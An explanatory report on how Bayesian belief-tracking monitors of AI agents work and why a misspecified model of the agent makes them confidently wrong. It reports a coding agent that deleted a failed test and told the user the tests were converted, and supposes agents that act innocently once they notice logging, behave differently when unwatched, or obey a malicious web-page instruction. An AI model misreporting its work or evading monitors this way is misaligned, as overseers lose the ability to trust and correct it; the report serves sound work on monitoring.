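# Keeping a monitor's beliefs about an AI agent reliable when its model of the agent is wrong

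## What is a belief-tracking monitor, and what does it assume?

An AI agent is a language model that works through a task on its own over many steps, using tools such as code execution. A runtime monitor watches the agent as it works, so that someone can step in before a mistake or an unauthorised action does harm. Some monitors judge each action separately. A belief-tracking monitor estimates the probability of a fact that nobody can observe directly, such as whether the agent is still following its instructions, and updates that probability after every step. The update relies on a model of the agent, which consists of a list of the conditions the agent might be in and assumptions about how those conditions change and what behaviour each one produces. For AI agents, this model is always wrong to some degree, and a wrong model can push the probability toward certainty without good grounds.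 Statisticians and control engineers studied this problem long before language-model agents existed.

### What the monitor observes

Most monitors start from the record of what the agent does. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), a report from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), says it is common practice to use a language model as the monitor. That model reads the agent's tool calls and outputs, its chain of thought (the reasoning text the agent writes as it works), or both. Monitors can also use activations, the numbers inside the network while it computes. A probe is a small classifier trained on activations, and Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) describes probes that detect in real time when a model is gaming its measure of success. Developers combine these sources. The internal system in OpenAI's *How we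 detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) starts with activation probes, followed by a model-based reviewer and an investigative agent, then automated investigation and human responders.

The sources can conflict within a single run. Zhang (2026), in *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, used language-model judges to examine 8,600 real coding sessions. In one session, the agent had to update a set of integration tests. It deleted a test it had failed to convert, mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, and then told the user that the integration tests were converted. Someone who read only the final message would have believed the job was finished.

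Even a complete record doesn't settle what an agent is trying to do. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies among the things that monitoring should catch. An unauthorised action may appear in the log, but the overseer has to infer the agent's strategy and intent. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni, Barnes and colleagues, 2025) recommends reading chains of thought for the intent to misbehave, but acknowledges that this method misses some misbehaviour. Chains of thought may also become weaker evidence. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) finds that better base models can do more reasoning without writing it down, and that reinforcement learning can increase a model's control over what it does write.

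The hidden state is the fact the monitor has to infer, and the monitor's belief is the probability it currently assigns to each possible hidden state.

### Prior, likelihood and posterior

Suppose a coding agent is either within its instructions (W) or outside them (O). At each step, a crude indicator may fire. It could be a rule that fires whenever the agent touches a file the task did not mention. Agents also do that for innocent reasons, so the indicator is weak. It fires with probability 0.4 at any step under W and 0.6 under O.

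The monitor starts with a prior, the probability of each state before any observation. Here the prior is 0.5 for both W and O. The likelihood is the probability of the observation given each state. Bayes' rule multiplies each state's prior by its likelihood, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. If the indicator fires at the first step, the products are 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30 for O and 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20 for W. Dividing each product by their sum gives the posterior, the belief after the observation, which is 0.6 for O.

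The arithmetic is easier in odds. A firing is 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 times as probable under O as under W, so each firing multiplies the odds of O by 1.5, and each silence divides them by 1.5. Taking natural logarithms turns these steps into addition and subtraction. The log-odds of O are zero when the odds are even, and each firing adds log 1.5 ≈ 0.405 to them, while each silence subtracts the same amount.

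Equal prior odds keep the example simple, but they understate how much evidence from the alarm a monitor would need. Zhang found severe cases of agents weakening oversight in 1.9% of the sessions from a public dataset. With 1.9% as its prior for O, a monitor would start at log-odds of −3.94 and need ten more firings than silences (20 firings and 10 silences, for instance) before O became the likelier state.

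### Predict, then update

An agent can change its behaviour during a run, so a monitor also needs a rule for how the hidden state changes. *Learning Robust Markov Models for Safe Runtime Monitoring* (2026) describes the standard model, a hidden Markov model, which consists of a finite set of states, a starting distribution over them, a probability for each transition between states, a set of possible observations, and a distribution over those observations for each state.

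Given these, the monitor computes its belief with a two-step recursion called a filter. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (Zhu, 2026) calls the steps prediction and update. The current belief in state s is b(s), the probability of moving from state r to state s is T(r, s), and the likelihood of observation x in state s is L(x, s).

Predict: b′(s) = the sum over all states r of T(r, s) × b(r)

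Update: new b(s) = L(x, s) × b′(s), divided by the sum of L(x, u) × b′(u) over all states u

The prediction step moves the belief forward in time before the new observation arrives. The update step then applies Bayes' rule, with the predicted belief b′ as the prior. The monitor can then discard the observation because, under the model's assumptions, the updated belief contains all the information the past provides about the present state.

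For two states the filter also has a log-odds form, which Song, Li and Liu (2026), in *Prefix-Safe Bayesian Belief Tracking for LLM Reasoning Reliability*, derive for a monitor of mathematical reasoning:

new log-odds = predicted log-odds + log of the likelihood ratio

If the hidden state cannot change, the prediction step has no effect, and the log-odds are the starting value plus a running sum of the evidence. If it can change, the prediction step alters the old log-odds before the new evidence is added, usually by pulling them toward zero.

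Published methods use both fixed and changing hidden states. *Rao-Blackwellized particle filter for agent's intention inference* (Wang, Guralnik and Dixon, 2025) uses noisy sightings of a moving agent's path to infer where it is heading. It treats the agent's intent (a goal location, the size of the goal region and an arrival time) as fixed, and assumes that the agent steers toward the goal so as to arrive on time. Song and colleagues use a changing state to track a piece of reasoning as it moves between high and low reliability, with one probability for going wrong and another for recovering. For a coding agent, a harmful goal present from the start would be a fixed state, but the monitor needs a changing state to represent gradual drift away from the task or a malicious instruction that the agent picks up from a web page halfway through.

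The table shows ten steps of a sample run in which the indicator fires seven times. The last column is calculated assuming that the agent switches between W and O, in either direction, with probability 0.05 at each step.

| Step | Indicator | Log-odds of O, fixed state | Belief in O, fixed state | Belief in O, changing state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | fires | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| 2 | silent | 0 | 0.50 | 0.49 |
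| 3 | fires | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.59 |
| 4 | fires | 0.811 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| 5 | silent | 0.405 | 0.60 | 0.56 |
| 6 | fires | 0.811 | 0.69 | 0.65 |
| 7 | fires | 1.216 | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| 8 | fires | 1.622 | 0.84 | 0.78 |
| 9 | silent | 1.216 | 0.77 | 0.67 |
| 10 | fires | 1.622 | 0.84 | 0.74 |

If the agent's state is fixed, only the number of firings and silences matters, not their order. Seven firings and three silences give 4 × 0.405 = 1.622, or a belief of 0.84. If the state can change, the order also matters, because older evidence is less informative about the agent's current state. The possibility of switching also keeps the predicted belief in O at the start of a step from exceeding 0.95, however many firings came before, whereas the fixed-state sum has no upper limit.

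### From scores to beliefs

Many monitors of language-model agents produce scores and do not contain an explicit filter. *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents* (2026) defines a monitor as a language model together with a prompt. The model reads an agent's whole trajectory, writes out its reasoning and ends with a suspicion score from 1 to 10. If it returns no usable score, the researchers enter a 5. The monitor prompt in *PreAct-Bench* (2026) is closer to a request for a belief. It asks for a number from 0 to 100, suggests treating that number as the probability that the trajectory contains something unethical, and reserves 50 for when the model has no idea whether it does.

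A monitor turns scores of this kind into a belief by scoring every step, adding up the evidence and comparing the total with a threshold. Suppose it judges a single step on its own, starting from even odds, and gives it 60 out of 100. If that 60 really is a probability, its log-odds are log(0.6/0.4) = 0.405, the same as the weight of one firing in the example. If the monitor instead scores the whole transcript up to each step, adding the scores counts the early steps repeatedly.

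A filter can also use such judgements directly. In *Belief at Risk* (2026), a language model gives a probability for each hidden state after every observation, and a Bayesian filter uses those probabilities as evidence. A common alternative is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM, which *Unveiling the Entropy Dynamics of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) uses to find the point where a model's reasoning passes from uncertainty to confidence. CUSUM adds up log-likelihood ratios as the fixed-state filter does, but resets the total to zero whenever it would turn negative, so a long stretch of innocent behaviour cannot offset later evidence against the agent. It raises the alarm when the total reaches a threshold. In the sample run, the total never falls below zero, so it matches the log-odds column, and a threshold of 1.5 would trigger the alarm at step 8.

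This method works best when the numbers it adds are true log-likelihood ratios. According to *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a classifier trained with the standard cross-entropy loss would learn exactly this ratio if training reached its optimum. The paper also shows that detecting a change takes longer when the score is not a linear rescaling of the ratio. A language model's rating on a scale from 1 to 10 isn't guaranteed to be either the ratio or a linear rescaling of it, and the number a model gives when asked for a probability may not be a true probability.

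It therefore matters whether a monitor is calibrated or only ranks runs well. *Model Validation of Agentic AI Systems* (Dixon, 2026) uses the usual definition of calibration, under which events given probability p happen in a proportion p of cases over the long run. Ranking is a weaker property, which requires only that bad runs tend to score higher than good ones. It is usually measured by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen bad run outscores a randomly chosen good one, with ties counting half. Song and colleagues point out that any strictly increasing transformation of the scores leaves AUROC unchanged but can raise or lower the Brier score, the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0).

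If a monitor assigns a belief of 0.6 to a group of runs, and 60% of them are outside their instructions, its Brier score on that group is 0.24. Multiplying every log-odds value by five keeps all runs in the same order, so AUROC doesn't change, but the 0.6 becomes 0.88 and the Brier score rises to 0.32. Answering 0.5 every time would have scored 0.25. This distortion is acceptable for a team that only wants to send the most suspicious runs to a human reviewer, because that only requires the order to be right. It is a problem for a rule such as "stop the agent when the probability of O passes 0.9", which requires the stated probabilities to match how often runs are actually outside their instructions.

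### When neither state is true

The running example assumes that the agent is in either W or O and that the indicator fires at the stated rates. It also assumes that the steps are independent of each other once the state is known, so ten observations count as ten separate pieces of evidence. Song and colleagues acknowledge that their own tracker violates this independence assumption, because each observation covers the whole text so far and overlaps heavily with the one before. They call it a misspecified monitoring model. A model is misspecified when no setting of its parameters matches the process that produces the data, so better parameter estimates cannot fix the problem.

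Suppose the agent in the sample run is doing something nobody planned for. A tool it needs is broken, and it keeps working around the problem by trying substitutes, opening configuration files and retrying. Its instructions neither permit nor forbid this. The indicator fires half the time, but the model has states with rates of 0.4 and 0.6 and none with 0.5. Dixon warns that a poor list of states can make beliefs systematically misleading even when the inference is otherwise accurate.

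The evidence from this agent averages zero, because a firing and a silence are equally likely and carry equal and opposite weight. A single run can still mislead the monitor. All the probability is divided between W and O, so any surplus of firings counts as evidence for O and any surplus of silences as evidence for W. An indicator that fires half the time will fire at least seven times in ten steps in about 17% of runs, and at most three times in another 17%. So in roughly one run in three, the fixed-state monitor assigns at least 83% probability to one of the two descriptions after ten steps, even though both are false.

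## In what ways can the monitor's model of the agent be wrong?

The monitor's list of hidden states had no entry for the agent with the broken tool. Four other parts of the model can be wrong: the assumed link between the agent's goal and its behaviour, the assumption that observations are independent, the assumed rate of change, and the assumption that the agent acts the same whether or not anyone is watching. A deployed monitor may well have all five faults, but it still helps to separate them because fixing one often does not fix the others.

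### Errors in the states, the evidence and the timing

A designer can fix a missing state by adding it, provided somebody has thought of it. A third state with a firing rate of 0.5 would cover the broken tool, but not an agent that misreads its instructions and deletes old log files that the user asked it to archive. O misdescribes this agent's intent, because it means to obey, and W misdescribes its actions.

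Observations are correlated when one cause produces several of them. Suppose the agent decides that it needs a settings file the task did not mention, then opens the file, edits it and reads it back. The indicator fires three times because of one decision. A monitor that treats the three observations as independent multiplies the odds of O by 1.5 each time and becomes more certain than the evidence justifies.

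A monitor that assumes the wrong rate of change in the agent's state will either respond too slowly to a change or discard old evidence too quickly. Suppose, as an extreme case, that the indicator doesn't fire for ten steps, the agent then obeys a malicious instruction on a web page, and the indicator fires at every step after that. A monitor that treats the state as fixed needs ten firings to return to even odds. A monitor that allows a 0.05 chance of switching at each step puts O above 0.5 at the fourth firing. But if the agent had a harmful goal from the start, the same allowance makes the monitor discard good evidence.

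The last error arises when the agent reacts to the monitor. Suppose an agent acting outside its instructions notices a line about logging in its prompt, and from then on touches only the files it was given. The indicator now fires with probability 0.4, the rate the monitor expects under W. The log-odds of O fall by 0.081 per step on average, so the monitor becomes more confident that nothing is wrong the longer the agent behaves this way.

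### From goals to behaviour

A monitor that has to infer intent depends most on the link between goals and behaviour. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) studies this inference by trying to recover an agent's reward function from its behaviour. A reward function assigns a number to each step an agent could take. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from this function and searches for behaviour that earns a high total.

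*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the fullest mathematical account of how this can fail. In its setting, an agent takes actions to move between the states of an environment, such as "the tests have failed". The hidden state that the monitor tries to infer is now the agent's reward function. A transition function gives the probability of each next state after each action, and a discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward count for less with every step of delay. The agent's policy is the probability it gives to each action in each state. Q*(s, a) is the total discounted reward the agent can expect if it takes action a in state s and acts perfectly afterwards.

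An IRL method also needs a behavioural model, a rule that turns a reward function into a policy. Most methods use one of three:

Optimal: the agent takes only actions with the highest Q*(s, a).

A Boltzmann-rational agent takes action a in state s with probability exp(β Q*(s, a)) divided by the sum of exp(β Q*(s, u)) over all available actions u.

A maximum causal entropy agent maximises its expected discounted reward plus, at every step, a bonus of α times the entropy of its action probabilities.

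The Boltzmann-rational agent makes mistakes, but it makes serious ones less often than minor ones, and a larger β makes all of them rarer. Entropy is highest when all actions are equally likely, so the third model describes an agent that prefers to act as randomly as its goal permits. Skalse and Abate suggest that this can capture limited ability, since such an agent avoids plans that a single slip would ruin.

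The running example contains a behavioural model of this kind. Suppose an agent acting outside its instructions values touching an unmentioned file 0.405 more than leaving it alone, and an agent acting within them values it 0.405 less. If the monitor assumes β = 1, the Boltzmann formula gives firing rates of 0.6 and 0.4. If the agent's real β is 2, the rates are 0.69 and 0.31, and the monitor gives each firing half the weight it should.

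### When even a correct model cannot tell two goals apart

An agent's behaviour may not reveal its goal, even if the monitor's model of that behaviour is exactly right. If two goals give every action the same probability, the likelihood ratio between them is 1 at every step, so the monitor's odds stay at their prior value however long it watches. This is called non-identifiability. A misspecified model, by contrast, can move these odds toward the wrong goal.

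Skalse and Abate work out which reward functions produce the same policy. Under the Boltzmann-rational and maximum-entropy models, two rewards produce the same policy only if they differ by a combination of two changes. One is potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. This shifts reward earlier or later without making any choice better or worse. The other alters the rewards for the possible outcomes of an action while keeping their average the same. Neither change affects how the reward ranks policies, so this ambiguity is harmless as long as the environment stays the same. The optimality model leaves more ambiguity, because rewards with the same best behaviour can rank other policies differently, except in an environment with one state and two actions.

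An ambiguity that is harmless in one environment can become serious when the environment changes. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) gives the example of an agent on a slippery grid. When the agent tries to go right, it moves right, up-right or down-right with equal probability, and the other directions work likewise. Suppose one reward function gives +1 for each of these three moves, and another gives −1 for moving straight right and +2 for each diagonal. Both have the opposite signs for leftward moves. On the slippery grid, both average +1 for trying to go right and −1 for trying to go left, so they produce identical behaviour. If the floor stops being slippery, an agent with the first reward function goes right and an agent with the second goes left.

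A coding agent could have the same ambiguity. An agent that wants to finish the task and one that wants to appear to have finished it may act identically during testing, where every claim gets checked, but they would act differently under lax supervision. Skalse and Abate prove that for all three behavioural models, any change in the transition function can make some pair of previously indistinguishable rewards rank policies in opposite orders. Any change in the discount factor can do the same, unless the agent's actions don't affect which state it reaches next.

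### How much error the standard models tolerate

The matching question for misspecification is how far the agent may depart from the assumed model before the inferred goal is wrong. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) gave the first exact answer. In its framework, the true reward produces the observed policy by one rule, and the IRL method looks for a reward that would produce the same policy by another rule, its behavioural model. The model is robust to the difference if every reward the method could settle on is equivalent to the true one. The framework assumes unlimited data. It also requires that the agent never does anything impossible under the model, and that the model identifies the reward well enough when the model is correct.

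They use two standards for whether an inferred reward is equivalent to the true one. The weaker requires the two rewards to have the same optimal policies, and the stronger requires them to rank all policies in the same order.

| Assumed model | Optimal policies are right if the agent really… | Ranking of all policies is right if the agent really… |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | no departure tolerated | no departure tolerated |
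| Boltzmann-rational | gives every action some probability, and its best actions the highest | is Boltzmann-rational, with any β |
| Maximum causal entropy | meets a condition with no simple description | maximises causal entropy, with any α |

The Boltzmann-rational model is the least strict of the three. Under the weaker standard, the agent can make mistakes in any pattern, as long as the best action for its goal is always the most likely one. A coding agent might fail this condition out of habit. Its most common response to a failed test might be to rerun the test unchanged, even though this serves none of its goals. A monitor that assumes Boltzmann rationality will then look for a goal that makes rerunning tests worthwhile.

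Tolerance of a wrong β is of limited use to a monitor, because the theorem guarantees the right ranking of policies only in the limit of unlimited data. It doesn't guarantee the right probability after ten steps, and the example with β = 2 showed that a wrong β changes the weight of every observation.

None of the three models is robust to a wrong discount factor or a wrong transition function. In their 2023 paper, Skalse and Abate proved this only for the requirement that the optimal policies match exactly, and they presumed that a small error in either would still give a nearly correct reward. Their later quantitative work shows that this is not guaranteed. It measures the distance between two rewards, which is 0 when they rank policies identically, 1 when they rank them in opposite orders and close to 0.5 for almost all pairs. No bound below 0.5 can be placed on the distance between the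 inferred and true rewards, however small the error in the discount factor or the transition function.

A version of their smallest example shows why. A coding agent has finished its changes and can either report at once, for a reward of 0, or run the tests and then report. Consider two possible goals:

- Goal A gives 1 for running the tests and 0 for the report that follows.
- Goal B gives 181 for running the tests and −200 for the report that follows.

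With a discount factor of 0.90, testing first is worth 1 under goal A and 181 − 0.90 × 200 = 1 under goal B, so the two goals produce the same behaviour. With a discount factor of 0.91, testing first is still worth 1 under goal A but is worth −1 under goal B, so the two goals lead to opposite choices. Suppose the agent uses 0.90 and the monitor assumes 0.91. The monitor sees the same behaviour whichever goal the agent has, so any single goal it infers will be wrong for at least one of the two possible agents.

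Small errors in the observed policy can also lead the monitor to infer a very wrong reward. A tiny reward that favours some policies over others ranks them in the opposite order from its negative. Yet under the Boltzmann-rational model, agents with either reward choose almost at random, so their policies are nearly identical. Skalse and Abate prove that no continuous behavioural model (one in which a small change in reward causes only a small change in policy) can rule out such cases. Excluding tiny rewards doesn't help, because a large reward can consist mostly of potential shaping, which doesn't affect the agent's choices, and a small part that does.

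These are worst-case theorems, and goal B is very odd. A single strange pair of rewards is enough to break a guarantee, even if inference would work well for nearly every reward an agent is likely to have. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this and note that restricting the possible rewards can remove the counterexamples. If a reward can attach to only one transition, for instance, the discount factor no longer affects which policies are optimal. They also cite 2021 experiments by Chan, Critch and Dragan in which wrong behavioural models caused large errors but better models reduced them. The theorems therefore rule out a general guarantee that a nearly right model gives a nearly right goal, but they don't show how often the inference fails in practice.

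### Misjudging what the agent could have done

Even if the monitor has the right rule for how the agent chooses between options, it will draw wrong conclusions if it has the wrong list of the options the agent considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) describes a shopper who buys an expensive, brightly packaged bag of peanuts because they never noticed the cheaper one. A robot that thinks the shopper saw both concludes that the shopper likes flashy packaging and high prices.

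A monitor can misread a coding agent in the same way. Suppose the agent needs a software library, but a network rule that the monitor doesn't know about blocks the installation. The agent can only copy code from an unrelated project or give up, and it copies the code. Under both W and O, the agent values copying one unit more than giving up. It values installing one unit more than copying under W, and one unit less than copying under O. With β = 1, copying is equally likely under W and O given the agent's real options, so a belief of 0.5 in O should not change. But a monitor that thinks the agent chose between installing and copying raises that belief to 0.73.

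Freedman and colleagues simulated errors of this kind in four small grid worlds, with 24 cases for each type of error. They compared the robot's belief with the belief it would have formed from the person's true options, and measured how much reward the robot lost by acting on the wrong belief. The median loss was zero for every type, so most errors did not change what the robot did. The robot tended to be overconfident when its list of the person's options was too short but included the best option, and underconfident by the same amount when its list was too long and the person also had the best option.

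The results were worst when each list lacked some of the other's options and only the robot's list included the best option. The average loss was then 2.06, compared with 0.23 when the robot's list also included everything the person could do. In the most harmful cases, the person chose the best of their bad options, which was the worst option on the robot's list, so the robot inferred the opposite of the person's true goal.

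Freedman and colleagues suggest erring toward a longer list. This would barely help in the coding example, where adding "give up" to the monitor's list lowers its belief in O only from 0.73 to 0.70. The monitor needs to know that the installation was blocked, which it could learn from a record of the agent's permissions.

### Misjudging what an overseer saw

A monitor's model of the agent can also be wrong because the people who judged the agent's past work made mistakes. The monitor's designers may have estimated the firing rates of 0.4 and 0.6 from runs that reviewers had labelled, and reviewers can only label what they notice. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (Lang and Forré, 2025) proposes modelling what reviewers believe the AI did, and interpreting their feedback as a judgement of the behaviour they thought they saw.

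In one model of human feedback, a reviewer scores an agent's work by multiplying the value they place on each feature by how strongly they believe it is present, then adding the results. One example has four features of code: vulnerabilities, syntax errors, simplicity and validity. The reviewer scores four pieces of code and misses a vulnerability in one of them. Because they never believe a vulnerability is present, their scores don't show how much they mind vulnerabilities, so a reward function that favours vulnerabilities fits the feedback as well as the true one does.

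This is another case of non-identifiability, because the ambiguity remains even with a perfect model of the reviewer's beliefs. Adding one piece of code with a vulnerability that the reviewer notices removes the ambiguity, even though the reviewer still misses the other vulnerability. More generally, Lang and Forré prove that the ambiguity disappears if weighted combinations of the reviewer's beliefs can reproduce the true features of everything the agent might do.

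Nobody has an exact model of a reviewer's beliefs, but Lang and Forré also prove that a substitute model works if it can represent every combination of values and feedback that the true one can, and if it leaves no ambiguity of its own. They suggest building the substitute from the internal representations of a large AI model, but their paper is theoretical and does not test this.

### What carries over from people to AI agents

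Most of this work aims to learn what people want, but Skalse and Abate's theorems assume nothing specific to people. They concern rules that turn rewards into policies, so they apply equally to an AI agent that fits the framework. For such an agent, the results on ambiguity, wrong dynamics and wrong discounting all hold, and misjudging the agent's options is still a danger.

The condition is hard to meet. The framework assumes a finite set of environment states, a fixed reward function and a policy that depends only on the current state. A language-model agent responds to its whole transcript, so the state would have to include everything it has read and written, and the agent would almost never meet the same state twice in a run. Its aims may also change partway through, or may not amount to a reward function at all. A language model does choose its next word with a formula like the Boltzmann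 one, but the scores in that formula rate possible next words rather than estimate how well an action serves a goal.

A designer also has no reason to expect an AI agent to depart from the standard models in the same ways people do. Skalse and Abate list several departures that psychologists have found in people, such as risk aversion and a tendency to discount the near future more steeply than the distant future. The designer would have to measure the agent's own departures.

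In some respects an AI agent is easier to study than a person. Researchers can run it a thousand times from the same starting point, which gives a much better estimate of its policy. They can also change its tools or permissions and run it again. Skalse and Abate cite work by Cao, Cohen and Szpruch showing that observations from several environments reduce the ambiguity about the reward. Developers can also train an agent toward a goal they have chosen and record how that goal affects its behaviour, although a goal that arises by accident may show up differently. All these methods assume that the agent behaves the same way in tests as in deployment, so they fail if it can tell the difference.

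A monitor also has an easier task than most IRL methods, because it only has to determine whether the agent is staying within its instructions, and many different rewards lead to the same answer. Its designers could therefore consider a short list of plausible goals and leave out oddities like goal B. This would make the link from goals to behaviour easier to get right, but it would also make the list more likely to omit the agent's real goal. Skalse and Abate warn that restricting the rewards helps only if the true one is still included.

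## Why does a monitor with a wrong model become certain?

After ten steps, a monitor with no entry for the broken tool can already give 0.84 probability to a false description of the agent. Longer runs make this worse, because Bayes' rule only compares the listed states with each other and never tests whether any of them describes the agent well.

### A comparison among the listed states

Suppose the agent with the broken tool works for 1,000 steps and the indicator fires 520 times. This count is not unusual, because an indicator that fires half the time will fire at least 520 times in about one run in nine. There are 40 more firings than silences, so the log-odds of O are 40 × 0.405 = 16.2, and the monitor assigns O about 11 million times the probability of W.

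But O describes this run badly. A state with a firing rate of 0.5 would give the same sequence a probability about 220,000 times higher than O does. The poor fit doesn't affect the monitor's belief, because Bayes' rule rescales the probabilities of the listed states to add up to 1. A state that predicts the data poorly can still get nearly all the probability if the other listed states predict the data much worse.

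*Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (Gelman and Shalizi, 2010) describes this as a general limit of Bayesian updating, which can only move probability among the hypotheses it started with. The paper also warns that adding a catch-all for "none of the above" is not a simple fix, because the catch-all needs its own likelihood, and the choice of likelihood can change the posterior substantially. For instance, a catch-all with a firing rate of 0.8 would be useless for the broken tool. The paper recommends also testing each model directly against the data.

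### Why the closest wrong model wins

The state that wins is the one with the smallest Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. Let g(x) be the true probability of observation x, and f(x) its probability under some model. The divergence of the model from the truth is

D = the sum over all x of g(x) × log(g(x)/f(x))

This divergence is how much an observation's true log-probability exceeds the model's, on average. It is zero if the model gives every observation its true probability, and positive otherwise. For the broken tool, the divergence of O is 0.5 × log(0.5/0.6) + 0.5 × log(0.5/0.4) ≈ 0.020. W has the same divergence, because 0.4 and 0.6 are equally far from 0.5.

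The link with the monitor's belief takes only a few steps:

1. Each observation adds log(f(x) under O / f(x) under W) to the log-odds of O.
2. This equals log(g(x)/f(x) under W) minus log(g(x)/f(x) under O).
3. On average, the first of these terms is the divergence of W and the second is the divergence of O.
4. After n independent observations, the log-odds have therefore moved by about n × (divergence of W − divergence of O).

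If one state has a smaller divergence than the other, the odds in its favour grow exponentially with the number of observations. Suppose the indicator actually fires with probability 0.55. The divergence is 0.005 for O and 0.046 for W, so the log-odds of O rise by about 0.041 per step on average. After 200 steps the log-odds average 8.1, which corresponds to a belief of 0.9997 in O, even though the model's firing rate for O is wrong.

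*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) proved an early version of this result. It also showed that several models can survive in the limit, and that the belief may then keep shifting among them. *Misspecification in infinite-dimensional Bayesian statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) extended the result to much larger classes of models and showed how quickly the belief concentrates. These classes need extra conditions, and *On Posterior Concentration in Misspecified Models* (Ramamoorthi, Sriram and Martin, 2013) gives examples where it isn't enough for the prior to put some probability near the closest model. A monitor with two or three fixed states avoids this difficulty.

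Most of these results assume independent observations, but an agent's actions are rarely independent. *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models* (Shalizi, 2009) proves that beliefs also concentrate when observations depend on each other in complicated ways, under conditions on both the data and the prior. Shalizi compares Bayesian updating to natural selection. Each hypothesis is like a type of organism, its probability is its share of the population, and its likelihood is its fitness. The fittest type takes over, but it can only be one that was present at the start.

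### When the models are equally wrong

The divergences of W and O are equal for the broken tool, so the log-odds don't tend to move in either direction. Yang and Zhu (2018) show in *The good, the bad, and the ugly* that the belief still moves close to 0 or 1 instead of staying near 0.5. Their fair-coin paradox compares two models of a fair coin, one giving heads a probability of 0.4 and the other 0.6. The running example is the same, with firings in place of heads.

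The average change per step does approach zero, but the belief depends on the total change, which spreads out as the run gets longer. Each step moves the log-odds up or down by 0.405 with equal probability, so their standard deviation after n steps is 0.405 × √n. To keep the belief between 0.01 and 0.99, the log-odds must stay within 4.6 of zero. In a run of 1,000 steps, this requires the final number of firings to be between 495 and 505. The range is about as narrow in longer runs, so the number of firings is less likely to fall within it.

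| Steps | Standard deviation of the log-odds | Runs with a belief between 0.01 and 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.1 | 72.9% |
| 1,000 | 12.8 | 27.2% |
| 10,000 | 40.5 | 8.8% |
| 100,000 | 128 | 2.8% |
| 1,000,000 | 405 | 0.9% |

In all other runs, the monitor assigns at least 99% probability to one state, and it picks W and O equally often, even though the data favour neither.

Huggins and Miller (2020), in *Reproducible Model Selection Using Bagged Posteriors*, prove a general version for pairs of equally wrong models. Under mild conditions, each model's probability approaches 1 in half of all large datasets and 0 in the other half. They also note that as a single dataset grows, the belief may swing forever between near-certainty in one model and near-certainty in the other.

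### Overconfident before it is reliable

Two models are rarely wrong by exactly the same amount, as they are in the fair-coin paradox, so Yang and Zhu also tried a case where one model is better. Suppose W has a firing rate of 0.42 instead of 0.4, while O stays at 0.6 and the true rate at 0.5. The divergence of W is now 0.013, compared with 0.020 for O, so the monitor must eventually settle on W. After 1,000 steps, however, it is more than 99% sure of O, the worse model, in 14.8% of runs, and more than 99% sure of W in about 59%.

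The log-odds drift toward W by 0.0074 per step, which adds up to 7.4 after 1,000 steps. Their standard deviation by then is 11.5, large enough to outweigh the drift in many runs. The total drift grows in proportion to the number of steps, but the standard deviation grows only with its square root, so the drift catches up after about 2,400 steps and is larger from then on. Random variation alone can push the belief past 99% much earlier, since the standard deviation reaches 4.6, the log-odds of a 99% belief, after about 160 steps.

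Yang and Zhu conclude that the method "becomes overconfident before it becomes reliable". In this example, the worse model exceeds 99% in more than 1% of runs at every length from 36 to 11,611 steps. An agent's run could easily fall within that range, so collecting more observations is not a safeguard unless the run can continue well past 11,611 steps.

The problem nearly disappears if both models are wrong in the same direction. With rates of 0.40 and 0.42 and a true rate of 0.5, the drift toward the better model is still 0.0074 per step, but the random variation is about nine times smaller because the two models assign nearly the same probability to every observation. By step 1,000, the better model almost always has the higher posterior probability.

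*When are Bayesian model probabilities overconfident?* (Oelrich, Ding and colleagues, 2020) finds the same pattern in linear regression. The variance of the log-odds depends directly on how far apart the models are, not on how wrong each one is. It is also larger when the models are flexible in different ways, or when they understate the noise in the data. Comparing a short list of very different models is therefore especially likely to produce overconfidence. This creates a tradeoff for a monitor's designer, because states that predict very different behaviour are also the easiest to tell apart when one of them is true.

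Oelrich and colleagues also show the effect in published research. One influential economics paper compared nine versions of a model of the economy and gave one of them a probability of 99%. Oelrich and colleagues repeated the comparison on 1,000 artificial datasets, which they made by resampling blocks of the original data. In 35% of these datasets, a single version received a probability above 99%, but which version it was varied among five of the nine.

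### Good, bad and ugly behaviour

Yang and Zhu sort comparisons between equally right or equally wrong models into three types, by what happens to the belief as the amount of data grows without limit. The examples in the last column assume an indicator that fires half the time.

| Label | What happens to the belief | When it happens | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good | It settles at a sensible value, such as 0.5 | The models are identical, or they overlap and fit best where they overlap | Both states have a rate of 0.4 |
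| Bad | It varies from run to run, anywhere between 0 and 1 | The models are different, but their best-fitting versions make the same predictions | One state allows any rate below 0.5 and the other any rate above 0.5 |
| Ugly | It approaches 0 in half of runs and 1 in the other half | The models are equally wrong, and their best-fitting versions make different predictions | The states have rates of 0.4 and 0.6 |

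In the "bad" example, the monitor's belief after a long run is about equally likely to take any value, so the monitor is more than 99% sure of one state or the other in only about 2% of runs. The belief is still arbitrary, but this is far less harmful than the "ugly" case, where nearly every long run ends in certainty. Giving each state a range of firing rates can therefore help, provided the ranges reach close enough to the true rate. Free parameters are not enough by themselves, since Yang and Zhu give examples of "ugly" behaviour in models that have them.

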